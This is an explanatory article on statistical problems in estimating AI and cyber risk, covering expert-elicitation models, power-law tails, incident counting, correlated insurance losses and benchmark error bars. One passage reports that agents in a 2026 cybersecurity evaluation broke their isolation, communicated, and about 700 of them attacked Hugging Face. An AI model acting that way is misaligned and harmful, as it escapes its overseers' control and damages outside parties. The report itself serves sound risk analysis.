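Some steps can be completed by more than one method. When an attacker can try two methods and needs only one to work, the models combine their probabilities using the formula for independent events, P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B). Two methods with a 30% chance of success each then give a 51% chance of completing the step.

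If both routes depend on the same weakness, so that they succeed or fail together, the chance that at least one works is 30%. Assuming independence gives 51%, so it can overstate the attacker's chances at this step by up to 70%. A milder and more plausible dependence matters much less. If half the targets are weak and half are strong, and each route works 50% of the time against weak targets and 10% of the time against strong ones, each route still works 30% of the time on average, and at least one works 47% of the time. If the second route works only where the first fails, at least one works 60% of the time, and assuming independence understates the risk.

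The models already account for some of the dependence. They treat mutually exclusive methods as a choice and do not add their probabilities. When two routes share a step, the methodology calculates that step only once.

### One expert at a time

The team combined the factors in a Monte Carlo simulation. Each run picked one expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplied the values.

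This avoids the problem with Froolow's shuffled survey answers. Suppose one expert expects 100 attempts with a 1% chance of success, and another expects 400 attempts with a 4% chance. Their forecasts are 1 and 16 successful attacks, which average 8.5. Pairing the attempts and success rates at random lowers the average to 6.25.

The same arithmetic applies to a single expert who is unsure which of those two situations is real. Once the simulation has picked an expert and fixed the AI's ability, it draws the number of attackers and the chance of success separately, which gives 6.25 even if the expert is certain that the high values occur together. Murray and colleagues acknowledge in their methodology paper that they did not measure how the two factors vary together, although they expect more people to attempt an attack that is more likely to work.

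That would make the estimate too low, but other links between the factors have the opposite effect. Some of the human experts thought that groups making many more attempts would attract attention. If that made each attempt less likely to succeed, drawing the factors separately would overstate the loss.

### Five specialists from one language model

The simulated experts included a network defender, a malware analyst and a researcher in AI security. Giving one language model five roles can bring out different arguments, but all five share its training and blind spots. If the errors in their estimates have a correlation of 0.8, for example, averaging the five estimates is only about as accurate as averaging 1.2 independent ones.

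The simulated experts' answers varied less than those of the human experts. This could reflect real agreement, as Murray and colleagues note, or a lack of diversity. A second round of estimates did not noticeably improve the results, whereas discussion usually helps human panels. The simulated experts also gave narrower ranges than the humans, especially for very capable AI, although the published prompt includes a statement that the model has been overconfident in the past.

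Both groups worked on the ransomware scenario, so their estimates can be compared directly. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average and never differed by more than 15%. But their estimates of attackers, attempts and damage were often lower, by up to 70%. Errors in the same direction compound when the factors are multiplied. Halving each of these three quantities makes the expected loss eight times smaller, which helps explain how the two groups' estimates of AI's effect on total loss could differ by more than a factor of ten.

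Nobody knows whether the simulated experts or the humans gave more accurate estimates. In their written reasons, the simulated experts sensibly doubted that skill at competition puzzles carries over to real attacks. But they sometimes predicted that a more capable AI would help attackers less than a weaker one, which makes little sense when the stronger system can do everything the weaker one can. The humans also made mistakes; one apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a figure three times lower. Murray and colleagues think the simulated estimates of total loss may be systematically too low. Eight of the nine models have no human estimates of AI's effect for comparison.

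### Bounded curves for rare, large losses

The team turned each expert's range into a probability curve. For probabilities it used the beta distribution, a flexible curve that lies between 0 and 1. For attackers, attempts and damage it used the PERT distribution, which is a beta curve stretched between a minimum a and a maximum b, with its peak at the most likely value m. Its mean is

(a + 4m + b) / 6

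The minimum and maximum are the values that make the curve best fit the expert's range. No run of the simulation can draw a value above the maximum.

This is easier to defend than it looks, because the curve for damage describes the expert's uncertainty about the average damage, not the damage from individual attacks. An average can lie within firm limits even when single losses have a heavy tail. But Murray and colleagues doubt that an expert can judge that average. They write that damage per attack probably has a fat tail, in which rare catastrophes contribute much of the expected harm, and that modelling this tail separately would probably be more accurate.

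Pareto distributions show how much is at stake. Let the smallest possible loss be $0.5 million, and compare tail exponents of 1.2 and 1.05.

| | Exponent 1.2 | Exponent 1.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Median loss | $0.89 million | $0.97 million |
| Mean loss | $3.0 million | $10.5 million |
| Mean of a PERT curve fitted to the losses | $2.6 million | $3.5 million |
| Mean if no loss can exceed $50 million | $2.0 million | $2.6 million |

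The medians in the two columns differ by only 9%, so an expert who knows the typical case well could hardly tell the columns apart, but the means differ by a factor of 3.5. With the smaller exponent, 96% of attacks cost less than the mean, and an expert who has seen 20 attacks has a 43% chance of having seen none above the mean.

The PERT curves in the third row have the same 95th percentile as the Pareto distributions and, like them, start and peak at $0.5 million. Replacing the Pareto with a PERT curve lowers the mean by about 15% in the first column and by two-thirds in the second.

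The last row counts every loss above $50 million as $50 million. This cap is realistic for the businesses in the ransomware scenario, which have yearly revenues of $10 million to $50 million. The cap brings the two means close together and leaves both PERT curves too high. A bounded curve is therefore a reasonable choice for attacks on single small firms. It is much riskier for the scenario in which an attack on a large electricity company cuts off about a million customers, because the ceiling on losses there is far higher and unknown.

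The shape of the curves also affected the published results. Murray and colleagues give two explanations for the two scenarios where AI lowered the expected loss, large-company ransomware and state espionage. The simulated experts expected clumsy AI tools to get in the attackers' way, and they often gave narrower, more symmetric ranges than the skewed baseline ones. The second effect can lower the mean by itself. For example, a baseline with a minimum of 0.5, a peak (the best guess) at 1 and a maximum of 20 has a mean of 4.1. If a simulated expert raises the peak by 20%, to 1.2, but cuts the maximum to 3, the mean falls by two-thirds, to 1.4.

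Readers can also misread the final distribution, which gives the uncertainty about the expected yearly loss but not how much actual losses vary from year to year. If an attack succeeds once a century and costs $5 billion, the expected loss is $50 million a year, and an expert might put it between $20 million and $100 million. The actual loss would be zero in 99 years and $5 billion in the other, both outside that range. Someone deciding how much money to hold in reserve needs to know the chance that losses will exceed a given amount, as Murray and colleagues recognise.

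It is common for risk models to leave this open, as theirs do. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) list dependence between parts of a risk model, and severe risks with few past cases, among the field's unsolved problems. They also warn that a single score can seem more precise than it is.

### A power law in insurance claims

Evidence about the tail has to come from real losses. In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) looked for it in insurance claims from 2020 to 2024. They used a language model to find over 150 events that each hit at least two organisations, such as a breach at a shared software supplier. These events were linked to more than 5,000 claims. Four were catastrophes that caused losses of around $1 billion or more, and the smaller ones are the "kittens" of the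 title.

The sizes of these events fit a power law with an exponent of 1.74. That is the exponent of the density, which gives the chance of an event of about size x. To get the chance of an event larger than x, one adds up the density over all larger sizes, and this lowers the exponent by one:

∫ t^−1.74 dt from x to infinity is proportional to x^−0.74

The tail exponent is therefore 0.74, and an event ten times as large is 5.5 times rarer. Because the exponent is below 1, the average event size would be infinite if this pattern continued to ever-larger events without limit.

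Henderson and colleagues measured size by the number of victims, which cannot exceed the number of organisations in the world. They weighted the count to allow for years with more or fewer claims. They did not measure size in money because insurers pay only the part of a loss between the deductible and the policy limit, and many claims were still open.

The tail of the financial losses could be heavier or lighter than the tail of victim counts. If the total loss grows in proportion to the number of victims raised to the power k, its tail exponent is 0.74/k. If the cost per victim is the same in events of every size, k is 1 and the exponent stays at 0.74. If bigger events cost less per victim and k is 0.7, the exponent is about 1.06 and the average is finite even without a ceiling. Henderson and colleagues cite evidence that the cost per stolen record falls in larger breaches, which suggests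 a k below 1. But the number of victims is only loosely related to the financial loss. The costliest event of the period ranked only third by number of victims.

The 0.74 figure is unsuitable as the tail exponent for damage in the SaferAI models because it comes from a different unit and describes events with many victims, while most of the SaferAI scenarios concern an attack on one target. The study is more useful as evidence that losses arrive in clusters, which makes the worst years much worse even if the expected yearly loss stays the same.

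With an exponent this low, the expected loss depends heavily on the ceiling on losses, which cannot be determined from five years of claims. Henderson and colleagues estimate that an event as large as MOVEit, the 2023 breach with the most victims in their data, happens about every 4.2 years, and in their worst case they assume it costs $2 billion. If losses are proportional to victims, the expected loss from events at least that large is about $5 billion a year with a ceiling of $200 billion, and about $10 billion a year with a ceiling of $2 trillion.

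They also cannot show whether the power law continues beyond the largest event. The standard test gave a p-value of 0.524, and researchers usually reject a power law only when the value is below 0.1. But a lognormal distribution and a power law that eventually drops off faster both fitted slightly better, though the differences were too small to count as evidence. Henderson and colleagues kept the pure power law because they wanted a worst case.

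Their main estimate is that an event 100 times the size of MOVEit, costing about $200 billion, happens every 206 years on average. They got this figure by resampling the data 10,000 times, fitting a power law each time and averaging the resulting waiting times. The standard deviation is 621 years, three times the average.

Averaging waiting times makes the event look rarer than averaging its yearly probability would. If half of the fits imply a wait of 50 years and half a wait of 1,000, the mean wait is 525 years, but the mean yearly probability is 1.05%, or once in 95 years. An insurer setting a premium needs the mean yearly probability. Extending the 4.2-year figure with the exponent of 0.74 gives about 127 years for the $200 billion event, so 206 years is probably too long for a worst case.

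Henderson and colleagues still make a fair case that insurers can cover the risk. In the past 20 years, five natural disasters have each cost more than $100 billion, two of them more than $200 billion, and the insurance market survived. They also expect people's reactions to limit the largest events. As news of the NotPetya attack spread, companies that had escaped it switched off their computers. Such reactions would make the tail thinner than that of a pure power law.

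### Baselines from before 2026

All of these estimates rely on stationarity. Much of the baseline data in the SaferAI models covers the two or three years before the study, which Murray and colleagues say was before criminals widely used AI. They argue that this supports treating the baseline as a world without useful AI. But they acknowledge that figures more than a year old may no longer hold, and that they often had to use such figures because data was scarce. They warn that ransoms and costs can vary greatly from year to year. Their notes on LockBit, a criminal group that rented out its ransomware, give an average of about $53,000 per attack in the United States between 2020 and mid-2023, and an average payout of about $30,000 in 2024, when police disrupted the group.

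Attack methods change as well as prices. Cl0p, another ransomware group, was once known for both locking its victims' files and stealing their data, but it increasingly just steals the data. A model built around locked files therefore describes fewer of the real attacks, even if its estimates were good at the start. Murray and colleagues expect such models to need constant updating and some to need replacing.

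Replacing the old baseline with data from 2026 would count AI's help to attackers twice, because the new figures already include that help and the models would then multiply them by AI's estimated effect. The baseline should be updated only for changes that AI did not cause, such as changes in how many victims pay and how well companies keep backups. The models' "state of the art" setting is also old, dating from October 2025. Their other setting, for AI that can solve the hardest tasks in both test sets, probably better represents attackers with the best systems of late 2026.

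Some assumptions about the future make the estimates too high. The models leave out new defences because Murray and colleagues expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. They also assume that every attacker can get around an AI system's safeguards. Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying by the probability of getting access once safeguards improve, but that factor should apply only to the loss that AI adds. If AI raises a scenario's expected loss from $50 million to $150 million, and safeguards stop half of the attackers from using it, the expected loss is $100 million. Multiplying the whole $150 million by one half would give $75 million, which wrongly assumes that attackers who can't use AI don't attack at all.

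## AI incident records and the price of insurance

Henderson and colleagues could measure the tail of cyber events because insurers had paid thousands of claims. Nobody has a comparable record of losses from AI failures, although insurers already have to quote prices for covering them. Researchers who want to know how heavy the tail of AI losses is have to work with news reports, severity ratings and mistakes made in tests.

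### Fitting a power law

The usual recipe comes from a 2009 paper by Aaron Clauset, Cosma Shalizi and Mark Newman. The analyst first picks a cutoff, because few datasets follow a power law all the way down to the smallest values. For n losses x1 to xn above a cutoff m, the best estimate of the tail exponent is

a = n / (ln(x1/m) + ln(x2/m) + … + ln(xn/m))

with a standard error of about a/√n. Suppose five losses exceed $1 million: $1.2 million, $1.5 million, $2 million, $3 million and $10 million. The logarithms add up to 4.68, so the exponent is 1.07. If the largest loss had been $30 million, the exponent would be 0.86 and the implied average loss would be infinite.

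Estimates of the tail index become more precise only slowly as losses are added. With 100 losses above the cutoff and an estimate of 1.1, the 95% range runs from about 0.9 to 1.3. The average loss is finite only if the index is above 1, so 100 losses are too few to tell whether it is finite. Narrowing the range to 0.05 on either side of the estimate takes about 1,900 losses above the cutoff.

The analyst then checks whether a power law is plausible by drawing many artificial datasets from the fitted curve and seeing how often they stray from a power law as far as the real data do. Almost any curve passes this test on a small dataset, so the analyst also has to compare the power law with other curves. For each loss, the analyst takes the logarithm of its probability density under the power law, subtracts the same figure for the other curve, and adds up the differences. If the sum is more than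 about twice its standard error above or below zero, one curve fits better than the other; otherwise, both remain possible.

A power law and a lognormal often fit the same loss data about equally well. On a plot with logarithmic axes, a power law is a straight line and a lognormal bends downwards. But if the logarithm of the loss has a standard deviation of 3, the lognormal's slope changes by only about 0.5 over a hundredfold range of losses, which is too slight a bend to see in a few dozen scattered points.

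### Severity scores

Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, compared how well five curves fit the error scores of 21 language models with downloadable weights. Each model answered 10,000 factual questions. Other language models scored the answers from 0 for a correct one to 4 for a confident fabrication, in steps of a half, and three people checked a sample of 519. A stretched exponential fit best for 13 models, a power law that eventually drops off faster for four, and a plain exponential for the remaining four, while a pure power law fit best for none.

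Wang describes the 17 models without an exponential best fit as heavy-tailed, meaning that their errors become rare more slowly than under an exponential curve. The choice of curve alone doesn't establish this, because a stretched exponential can also fall faster than an ordinary one, depending on its shape. Wang acknowledges that a scale that stops at 4 has no tail in the strict sense.

The larger difficulty is that nobody knows how much harm a point on Wang's severity scale represents. Wang borrows a formula from seismology in which each extra point makes errors 10^b times rarer. The models DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B were each wrong 58.6% of the time, but b was 0.655 for DeepSeek and 1.122 for Ministral, so errors became rarer with severity much more slowly in DeepSeek's answers. For earthquakes, such a formula implies a power law in energy, because each step in magnitude multiplies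 the energy by a known factor. If each point on Wang's scale multiplied the harm by k, the tail exponent of the harm would be b/log10(k), ignoring the scale's ceiling.

| Each point multiplies the harm by | Tail exponent, DeepSeek-V3.2 | Tail exponent, Ministral-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 0.33 | 0.56 |

The same scores are therefore compatible with a finite average harm for both models, for one of them, or for neither.

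The relationship between model size and tail weight also depends on the cutoff. Among the 14 models with a standard "dense" design, larger ones had heavier tails when Wang used software to choose a cutoff for each model (the correlation between size and b was −0.56). With a cutoff of 1.5 for every model, larger ones had lighter tails (+0.84). Wang suggests that larger models make fewer small slips, but that fabrications are a bigger share of their remaining mistakes. If that is right, b describes whichever part of the distribution the cutoff selects.

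Wang also tried to use the tail for prediction, as an insurer would want to. Wang fitted b to errors on easy questions and extrapolated to severe errors on hard ones. The result was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual figure for only four of the 21 models, and too low for the other 17. The slope hardly differed between easy and hard questions, but hard questions produced more errors at every level of severity, and Wang could not tell from the easy questions how many more.

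Ratings of real incidents have the same problem with units. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analysed 1,498 incidents from the June 2026 export of the MIT AI Incident Tracker. Each incident has ratings from 0 to 5 for ten kinds of harm, with separate ratings for direct, indirect and inferred harm. Most ratings are low. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents have a 1 and ten have a 5.

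If a rating of 1 means a loss of $1,000 and each further point triples the loss, the ten worst incidents cost $810,000 in total, less than the 1,166 mild ones. If each further point multiplies the loss by ten, the ten worst cost $100 million, about 86 times as much as the mild ones. The ratings rank incidents by severity but don't measure the size of the losses, so any tail an analyst infers from them comes from the chosen multiplier.

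Giudici and colleagues avoid this by not fitting a tail. They calculate Gini indices, which measure concentration, and find the highest values for environmental and infrastructure harm. Their index measures how unevenly the incidents are spread over the five positive ratings, and is highest when they all have the same rating. By their formula the maximum is about 0.462. Environmental harm scores 0.461 because almost every AI incident in the tracker has the same environmental rating, and their separate severity measure shows that this rating is low. Giudici and colleagues warn that a high index doesn't mean high severity, but they also suggest that the top categories may deserve closer examination, which the index alone doesn't justify.

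In a third set of ratings, the total harm depends heavily on how two fatal crashes are rated. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, looked at 75 incidents with self-driving and partly automated cars in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built mainly from press reports. Of these, 96% were rated negligible or minor, and none was rated severe. But the ratings come from a scale for national-security impact, on which neither a fatal Tesla crash in 2016 nor a fatal Uber crash in 2018 counted as severe. Abraham and colleagues gave the four severity levels weights of 1, 3, 10 and 50, so the 75 incidents total 180. Moving those two crashes to "severe" would raise the total to about 275, and they would account for more than a third of it.

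### Counting headlines

The largest dataset does not include amounts of harm. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RiskNet*, used language models and matching software to sort about 265,000 news reports, mostly in English and Chinese, into 54,386 AI incidents. About 30% of the incidents have a single report, the average is 4.87 reports, and the maximum is 151. The upper part of the distribution is roughly straight on logarithmic axes, with an exponent of about 2.53. If that is the exponent of the density, as their symbol for it suggests, the tail exponent is about 1.53.

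The tail exponent, whether 2.53 or 1.53, measures how unevenly journalists spread their attention. A power law with either exponent also fits the largest incidents badly. About 1,900 incidents have more than 20 reports. If a pure power law held from there upwards, the largest incident would typically have about 400 reports with an exponent of 2.53, and about 2,800 with 1.53. It has 151, and Zhang and colleagues accordingly call the distribution truncated. Some of the truncation may come from their software, which compared each report only with the 150 most similar ones in each of two searches. The size of the largest incident is suspicious because it is just one report above that limit.

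California's collision data can be used to test whether press coverage is a good proxy for harm, because companies that test self-driving cars there must report every collision to the state. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the press-based incidents month by month and found a correlation of only 0.12. After a robotaxi from the company Cruise dragged a pedestrian in October 2023, Cruise suspended its operations. Its collisions fell almost to zero, while the press-based measure of risk rose.

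Selective news coverage can make the tail of losses look heavier than it is. If the chance that an incident reaches the news is proportional to the loss raised to the power s, the tail exponent estimated from news reports is lower than the true one by s. For example, if the true exponent is 1.5 and the chance of coverage grows with the square root of the loss, an analyst would find an exponent of 1 and wrongly conclude that the average loss is infinite. Confidential settlements have the opposite effect because they hide some of the largest losses.

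### Can a sudden change create a heavy tail?

With data this weak, a theoretical reason to expect one kind of tail would be valuable, and *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) proposes one. In its model, a quantity such as the computing power behind an AI system or the intensity of attacks on it fluctuates at random. While that quantity is below a critical threshold, the system stays in a safe state and the loss is zero. Above the threshold, the safe state disappears and the system jumps to another state, in which the loss may be very large.

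Whether the losses have a heavy tail depends on what happens just past the threshold. Let d be the distance beyond it. In a runaway version of the model, the loss grows without limit as d shrinks towards zero, for example as 1/d^k. A loss above y then requires d to be smaller than y^(−1/k), and the chance of landing in so narrow a strip is proportional to its width:

P(loss > y) is proportional to y^(−1/k)

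This is a power law with a tail exponent of 1/k, and it appears even if the fluctuating quantity follows a bell curve. But it requires a loss with no upper limit, and it implies that the harm is greatest when a system has barely crossed the threshold.

In Perrier's working example, which mathematicians call a fold, the new state instead grows as the square root of d. If the loss is the square of the state, it is proportional to d, and its tail is exactly as heavy as that of the fluctuating quantity. If that quantity follows a bell curve, the loss has a thin tail. Perrier gets a heavy tail by assuming that the quantity can reach extreme values often enough, and the jump does not make it any heavier.

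The paper's main theorem mixes the two versions. It assumes that the required distance shrinks to zero as the loss grows, as in the runaway case, but also that every system beyond that distance suffers the loss, as in the fold. Taken literally, these assumptions give an infinite loss a positive probability.

The model is a better argument against stationarity. As long as the quantity stays below the threshold, the record contains no losses, however long it is, and therefore no information about the losses that would occur above the threshold. Perrier suggests monitoring the quantity and keeping it well away from the threshold, but concedes that it is open to debate what the quantity would be in a real AI system.

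### One event or 700?

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been communicating, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

Someone entering this in a database has to decide whether to count it as one event with 700 participants or as 700 small events. The harm is the same either way, but the first choice creates an extreme outlier that could dominate any fitted tail, while the second raises the frequency and leaves the tail empty.

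For estimating how often such attacks happen, counting the incident as one event is much more accurate than counting each participating agent. Treating the agents as independent would give the 58% participation rate a standard error of only 1.4 percentage points, as if the evaluation had been repeated 1,200 times. But the agents shared messages and a goal, so they were not separate trials, and a second run might have had no attack at all. The dependence was not total, since about 500 agents didn't join. A useful record would include both the common cause and the number of agents.

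Every incident dataset depends on a rule for grouping reports into incidents. Zhang and colleagues added a report to an incident only if their software matched it to every report already there. When they tried a looser rule, which grouped reports A and C if both matched report B, more than 260,000 reports merged into a single incident. Their strict rule probably splits incidents too often, since it produced 476 incidents in a test with 351 known ones. Splitting large incidents makes the tail look thinner.

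Whether an insurer counts losses as one event or many can determine who pays for them. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a July 2026 plan for an AI insurance market, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues point out that billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers were one event or two. Suppose that each of 700 intrusions costs a client $50,000, or $35 million in all, and that for each event the policy pays up to $10 million after a $100,000 deductible. If the intrusions count as one event, the insurer pays $10 million. If they count as 700, each loss is below the deductible and the insurer pays nothing. With a $10,000 deductible, the insurer is better off if they count as one event, because it still pays $10 million, whereas 700 events would cost it $28 million unless the policy also had a yearly limit.

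Insurance policies contain clauses that bundle related losses, and courts have traditionally looked at whether the losses were close in time and place. Trout and colleagues note that this test works poorly for digital harm. They suggest that the contract should specify what makes losses related. For instance, it could state whether similar false answers from an AI system count as one loss if they all stem from the same bad dataset.

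### A thousand policies with a shared model

An insurer can live with uncertainty about each client if the clients' losses are independent, because good and bad luck cancel out over many policies. Suppose it sells n policies, each with a probability p of a loss during the year, and let ρ be the correlation between any two of them. The standard deviation of the number of losses is

√(n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ))

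With 1,000 policies and a 1% chance of loss on each, the insurer expects 10 losses a year. The standard deviation is about 3 if the losses are independent and about 22 if the correlation between them is 0.05. A correlation of 0.05 is small for any one pair of clients. When one has a loss, the chance that the other has one rises from 1% to about 6%. The standard deviation still grows this much because 1,000 policies form nearly half a million pairs, and the correlation in each pair adds to the variance of the total.

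| Correlation between two policies | Standard deviation, 1,000 policies (10 expected losses) | Standard deviation, 10,000 policies (100 expected losses) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 4.4 | 33 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 22 | 223 |

If losses are independent, selling ten times as many policies cuts the standard deviation of total losses from 31% of expected losses to 10%. With a correlation of 0.05 between losses, the standard deviation stays above twice the expected losses, however many policies the insurer sells.

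An insurer that knows the correlation still can't work out how bad the worst years will be. In one scenario, one year in 20 is bad for everyone who uses AI, perhaps because attackers find a new trick, and about 107 of the 1,000 clients have a loss in such a year, compared with 5 in other years. In another, a flaw in a shared model hits all 1,000 clients at once, but only about once in 2,000 years. Both scenarios give 10 expected losses a year and a correlation of 0.05.

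| | Standard deviation | Losses in a one-in-250-year event | Largest plausible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent losses | 3 | 19 | about 30 |
| A bad year every 20 years | 22 | about 120 | about 150 |
| A flaw that hits everyone every 2,000 years | 22 | 19 | 1,000 |

Insurers often set aside enough capital to cover a loss expected about once in 200 or 250 years. By that measure, the portfolio in which every client can fail together looks exactly as safe as the one with independent losses.

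Bad years, in which many clients have losses at once, raise the price of insurance even if the average client is no riskier. If each loss costs $1 million, the expected loss is $10,000 per policy. Suppose the insurer must also hold enough capital to cover losses above the expected level in a one-in-250-year event, and that this capital costs 10% a year. The premium is then about $10,900 if losses are independent, and about $21,000 if a bad year occurs every 20 years.

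### Exclusions and low limits

According to Trout and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply more than 80% of the AI models that businesses build on, so a fault in one model could reach thousands of policyholders. They also list other shared causes of loss. Three cloud companies provide around 60% of the computing that AI agents run on. A single court ruling can make many clients liable at once. A new model that is good at finding security holes in other people's software can raise everyone's losses, even if the model itself has no flaw.

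Insurers have mostly responded by limiting what they cover. Since January 2026, standard wording from the Insurance Services Office, a US organisation that drafts policy language, has let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have filed their own exclusions, and US regulators have approved more than 80% of such forms. A few insurers and specialist agencies sell policies written for AI, with limits of up to $50 million. To limit their exposure to shared models, insurers exclude some losses that start with the model's supplier, such as those from large outages. Trout and colleagues recommend that, for now, insurers also exclude losses from false answers and systematic defects that originate in the supplier's model.

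A policy limit protects an insurer well against one enormous claim. Like the $50 million cap on losses in the ransomware example, it makes the average payout much less sensitive to the tail exponent, so an insurer can price the policy without knowing the tail very well. The limit gives much less protection against many claims at once, which is why insurers want exclusions too. If a thousand policies with $50 million limits all paid out in full, they would cost $50 billion, about the level above which Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer virtually no cover.

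An exclusion leaves the risk with the clients, who are less able to spread it. It is also hard to apply, because to reject a claim the insurer has to show that the loss was caused by the supplier's model and not by how the client set it up. Trout and colleagues say this is often impossible without detailed logs. As of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was still in older policies that neither mention AI nor charge for it.

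The supplier's market share may overstate how much would fail together. Trout and colleagues note that each supplier runs several families of models with different weaknesses, that most application developers keep a backup from another supplier, and that companies patch flaws quickly. A backup helps more in an outage, which everyone notices, than when a model keeps running but gives wrong answers. Researchers have demonstrated attacks that could spread across many AI systems, but none has yet caused a major loss.

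Trout and colleagues see signs that the tails are getting heavier. In 2022, a typical case was an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy. By 2025, a Minnesota solar company was suing Google over false claims in Google's AI search results, which the company said had cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts, and families were bringing wrongful-death suits that might each settle for millions.

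Part of such a rise would happen even if the tail stayed the same, because the largest loss tends to grow with the number of incidents. With a tail exponent of 1.2, four times as many incidents typically make the largest one about three times as large. The rise from a refund to tens of millions is much bigger than that, so something else has probably changed, most obviously the importance of the work people hand over to AI. But these are a handful of memorable cases, and a sum sought in a lawsuit may never be paid. Trout and colleagues say only that the distribution could become heavy-tailed if nobody works to control the extremes. Their lead author works for a company that insures AI risks, and so has a commercial interest in the subject.

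They think AI can be insured despite poor data. The length of the tasks that AI agents can complete alone doubles about every four months, so past claims will always be out of date, and they propose basing prices on regular tests of each client's system instead. They cite nuclear power as a precedent. From the 1970s on, nuclear insurers priced accident risk remarkably well with very few accidents to learn from, partly because they employed engineers and inspected the plants.

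### Fewer incidents per use

The same plan contains the best evidence that AI is becoming safer to insure. Trout and colleagues built an incident index from press-reported incidents, lawsuits and disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, and a usage index from user numbers, messages, computing volume and business spending. Between 2023 and 2025, the incident index grew to 3.8 times its initial level and the usage index grew to 19 times its initial level, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%.

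The direction of the fall is fairly robust, since leaving out any one data series still gives a fall of between 69% and 89%. The size is much less certain because the series measure different things. Press-reported incidents per dollar of business spending fell by 91%. In the only comparison within a single company, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold between 2024 and 2025 while messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, a fall of about 12% per message. Better detection may have hidden some of the improvement at OpenAI, since a company that searches harder for misuse finds more of it. The press data probably overstate the improvement, because journalists lose interest in failures that have become routine. Trout and colleagues acknowledge these weaknesses and draw no firm conclusion from three yearly figures.

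Incident rates are easier to calculate for self-driving cars because incidents can be counted per mile driven. Abraham and colleagues counted 39 press-reported incidents over 23.4 million autonomous miles in California between December 2020 and November 2024. The rate per mile trended downwards, but chance alone could easily have produced that trend.

A lower incident rate per use doesn't necessarily mean lower premiums. If clients use AI 19 times as much and have a fifth as many incidents per use, they still have nearly four times as many incidents in total. The expected cost per use also depends on severity, and a fivefold rise in the average loss per incident would cancel an 80% fall in frequency.

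A falling rate is also weak evidence about shared failures. Suppose ordinary failures become 80% rarer in the portfolio with a flaw that hits all 1,000 clients about once in 2,000 years, while the flaw stays as likely as before. The expected number of losses falls from 10 a year to 2.4, but the standard deviation stays at 22.

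## Error bars on benchmark and safety test scores

If insurers priced AI policies on regular tests of each client's system, they would need to know how precise the test scores are. So would anyone who reads that a model scored 75% on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) or gave no harmful answers in 3,000 attempts.

For a test with n questions, each marked right or wrong, and a share s of right answers, the usual standard error is

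SE = √(s × (1 − s) / n)

The 95% interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it. With 1,000 questions and a score of 75%, the interval is 75% plus or minus 2.7 percentage points. If an evaluator repeated the test many times with fresh questions, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the model's true accuracy.

The formula assumes that the questions are independent draws from one population and that there are enough of them for the average score to follow a bell curve over repeated tests. The central limit theorem guarantees the bell curve for very large tests but doesn't give a minimum size.

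### Questions that come in groups

Many benchmarks ask several questions about the same passage of text, or fill one template with different numbers. A model that misreads a passage tends to get all the questions about it wrong, so the answers are not independent.

Suppose each score has variance v, the questions come in groups of m, and two scores from the same group have a correlation of r. The variance of the average is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by n². There are n variances. Each question also has m − 1 others in its group, which adds n × (m − 1) covariances of size r × v. The total is

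(n × v + n × (m − 1) × r × v) / n² = (v/n) × (1 + r(m − 1))

Survey statisticians call the factor 1 + r(m − 1) the design effect. Dividing n by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent questions that would carry as much information.

For 1,000 questions in 50 groups of 20, with a within-group correlation of r = 0.3, the design effect is 6.7. The test is as informative as about 149 independent questions, and the error bar grows by a factor of √6.7, or about 2.6, from 2.7 points to 6.9. Doubling the number of groups would double the effective sample size. Doubling the number of questions in each group would raise it only to 157, and adding still more questions to the same 50 groups could not raise it above 50/0.3, or about 167.

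This correction is decades old in other sciences. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a paper from Anthropic, brought it to language models, with a version that handles groups of unequal size and doesn't require knowing r in advance:

clustered SE = √(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄))

Here s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different questions in the same group. If scores within groups tend to fall on the same side of the average, the sum is positive and the error bar widens.

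Miller applied both formulas to the scores of Anthropic models on three benchmarks. The last column below is the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Usual SE (points) | Clustered SE (points) | Ratio | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM (maths in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | about 710 |
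| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |

The correction is large for DROP and trivial for RACE-H, so an evaluator has to measure the correlation rather than assume a typical value. The correction is near the upper extreme for *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance. It generates about 45 questions from each maintenance rule, and questions from the same rule have a correlation of about 0.9. Its thousands of questions therefore provide only as much information as about 130 independent ones, and accounting for this increases the error bar from 1.2 points to 7.5.

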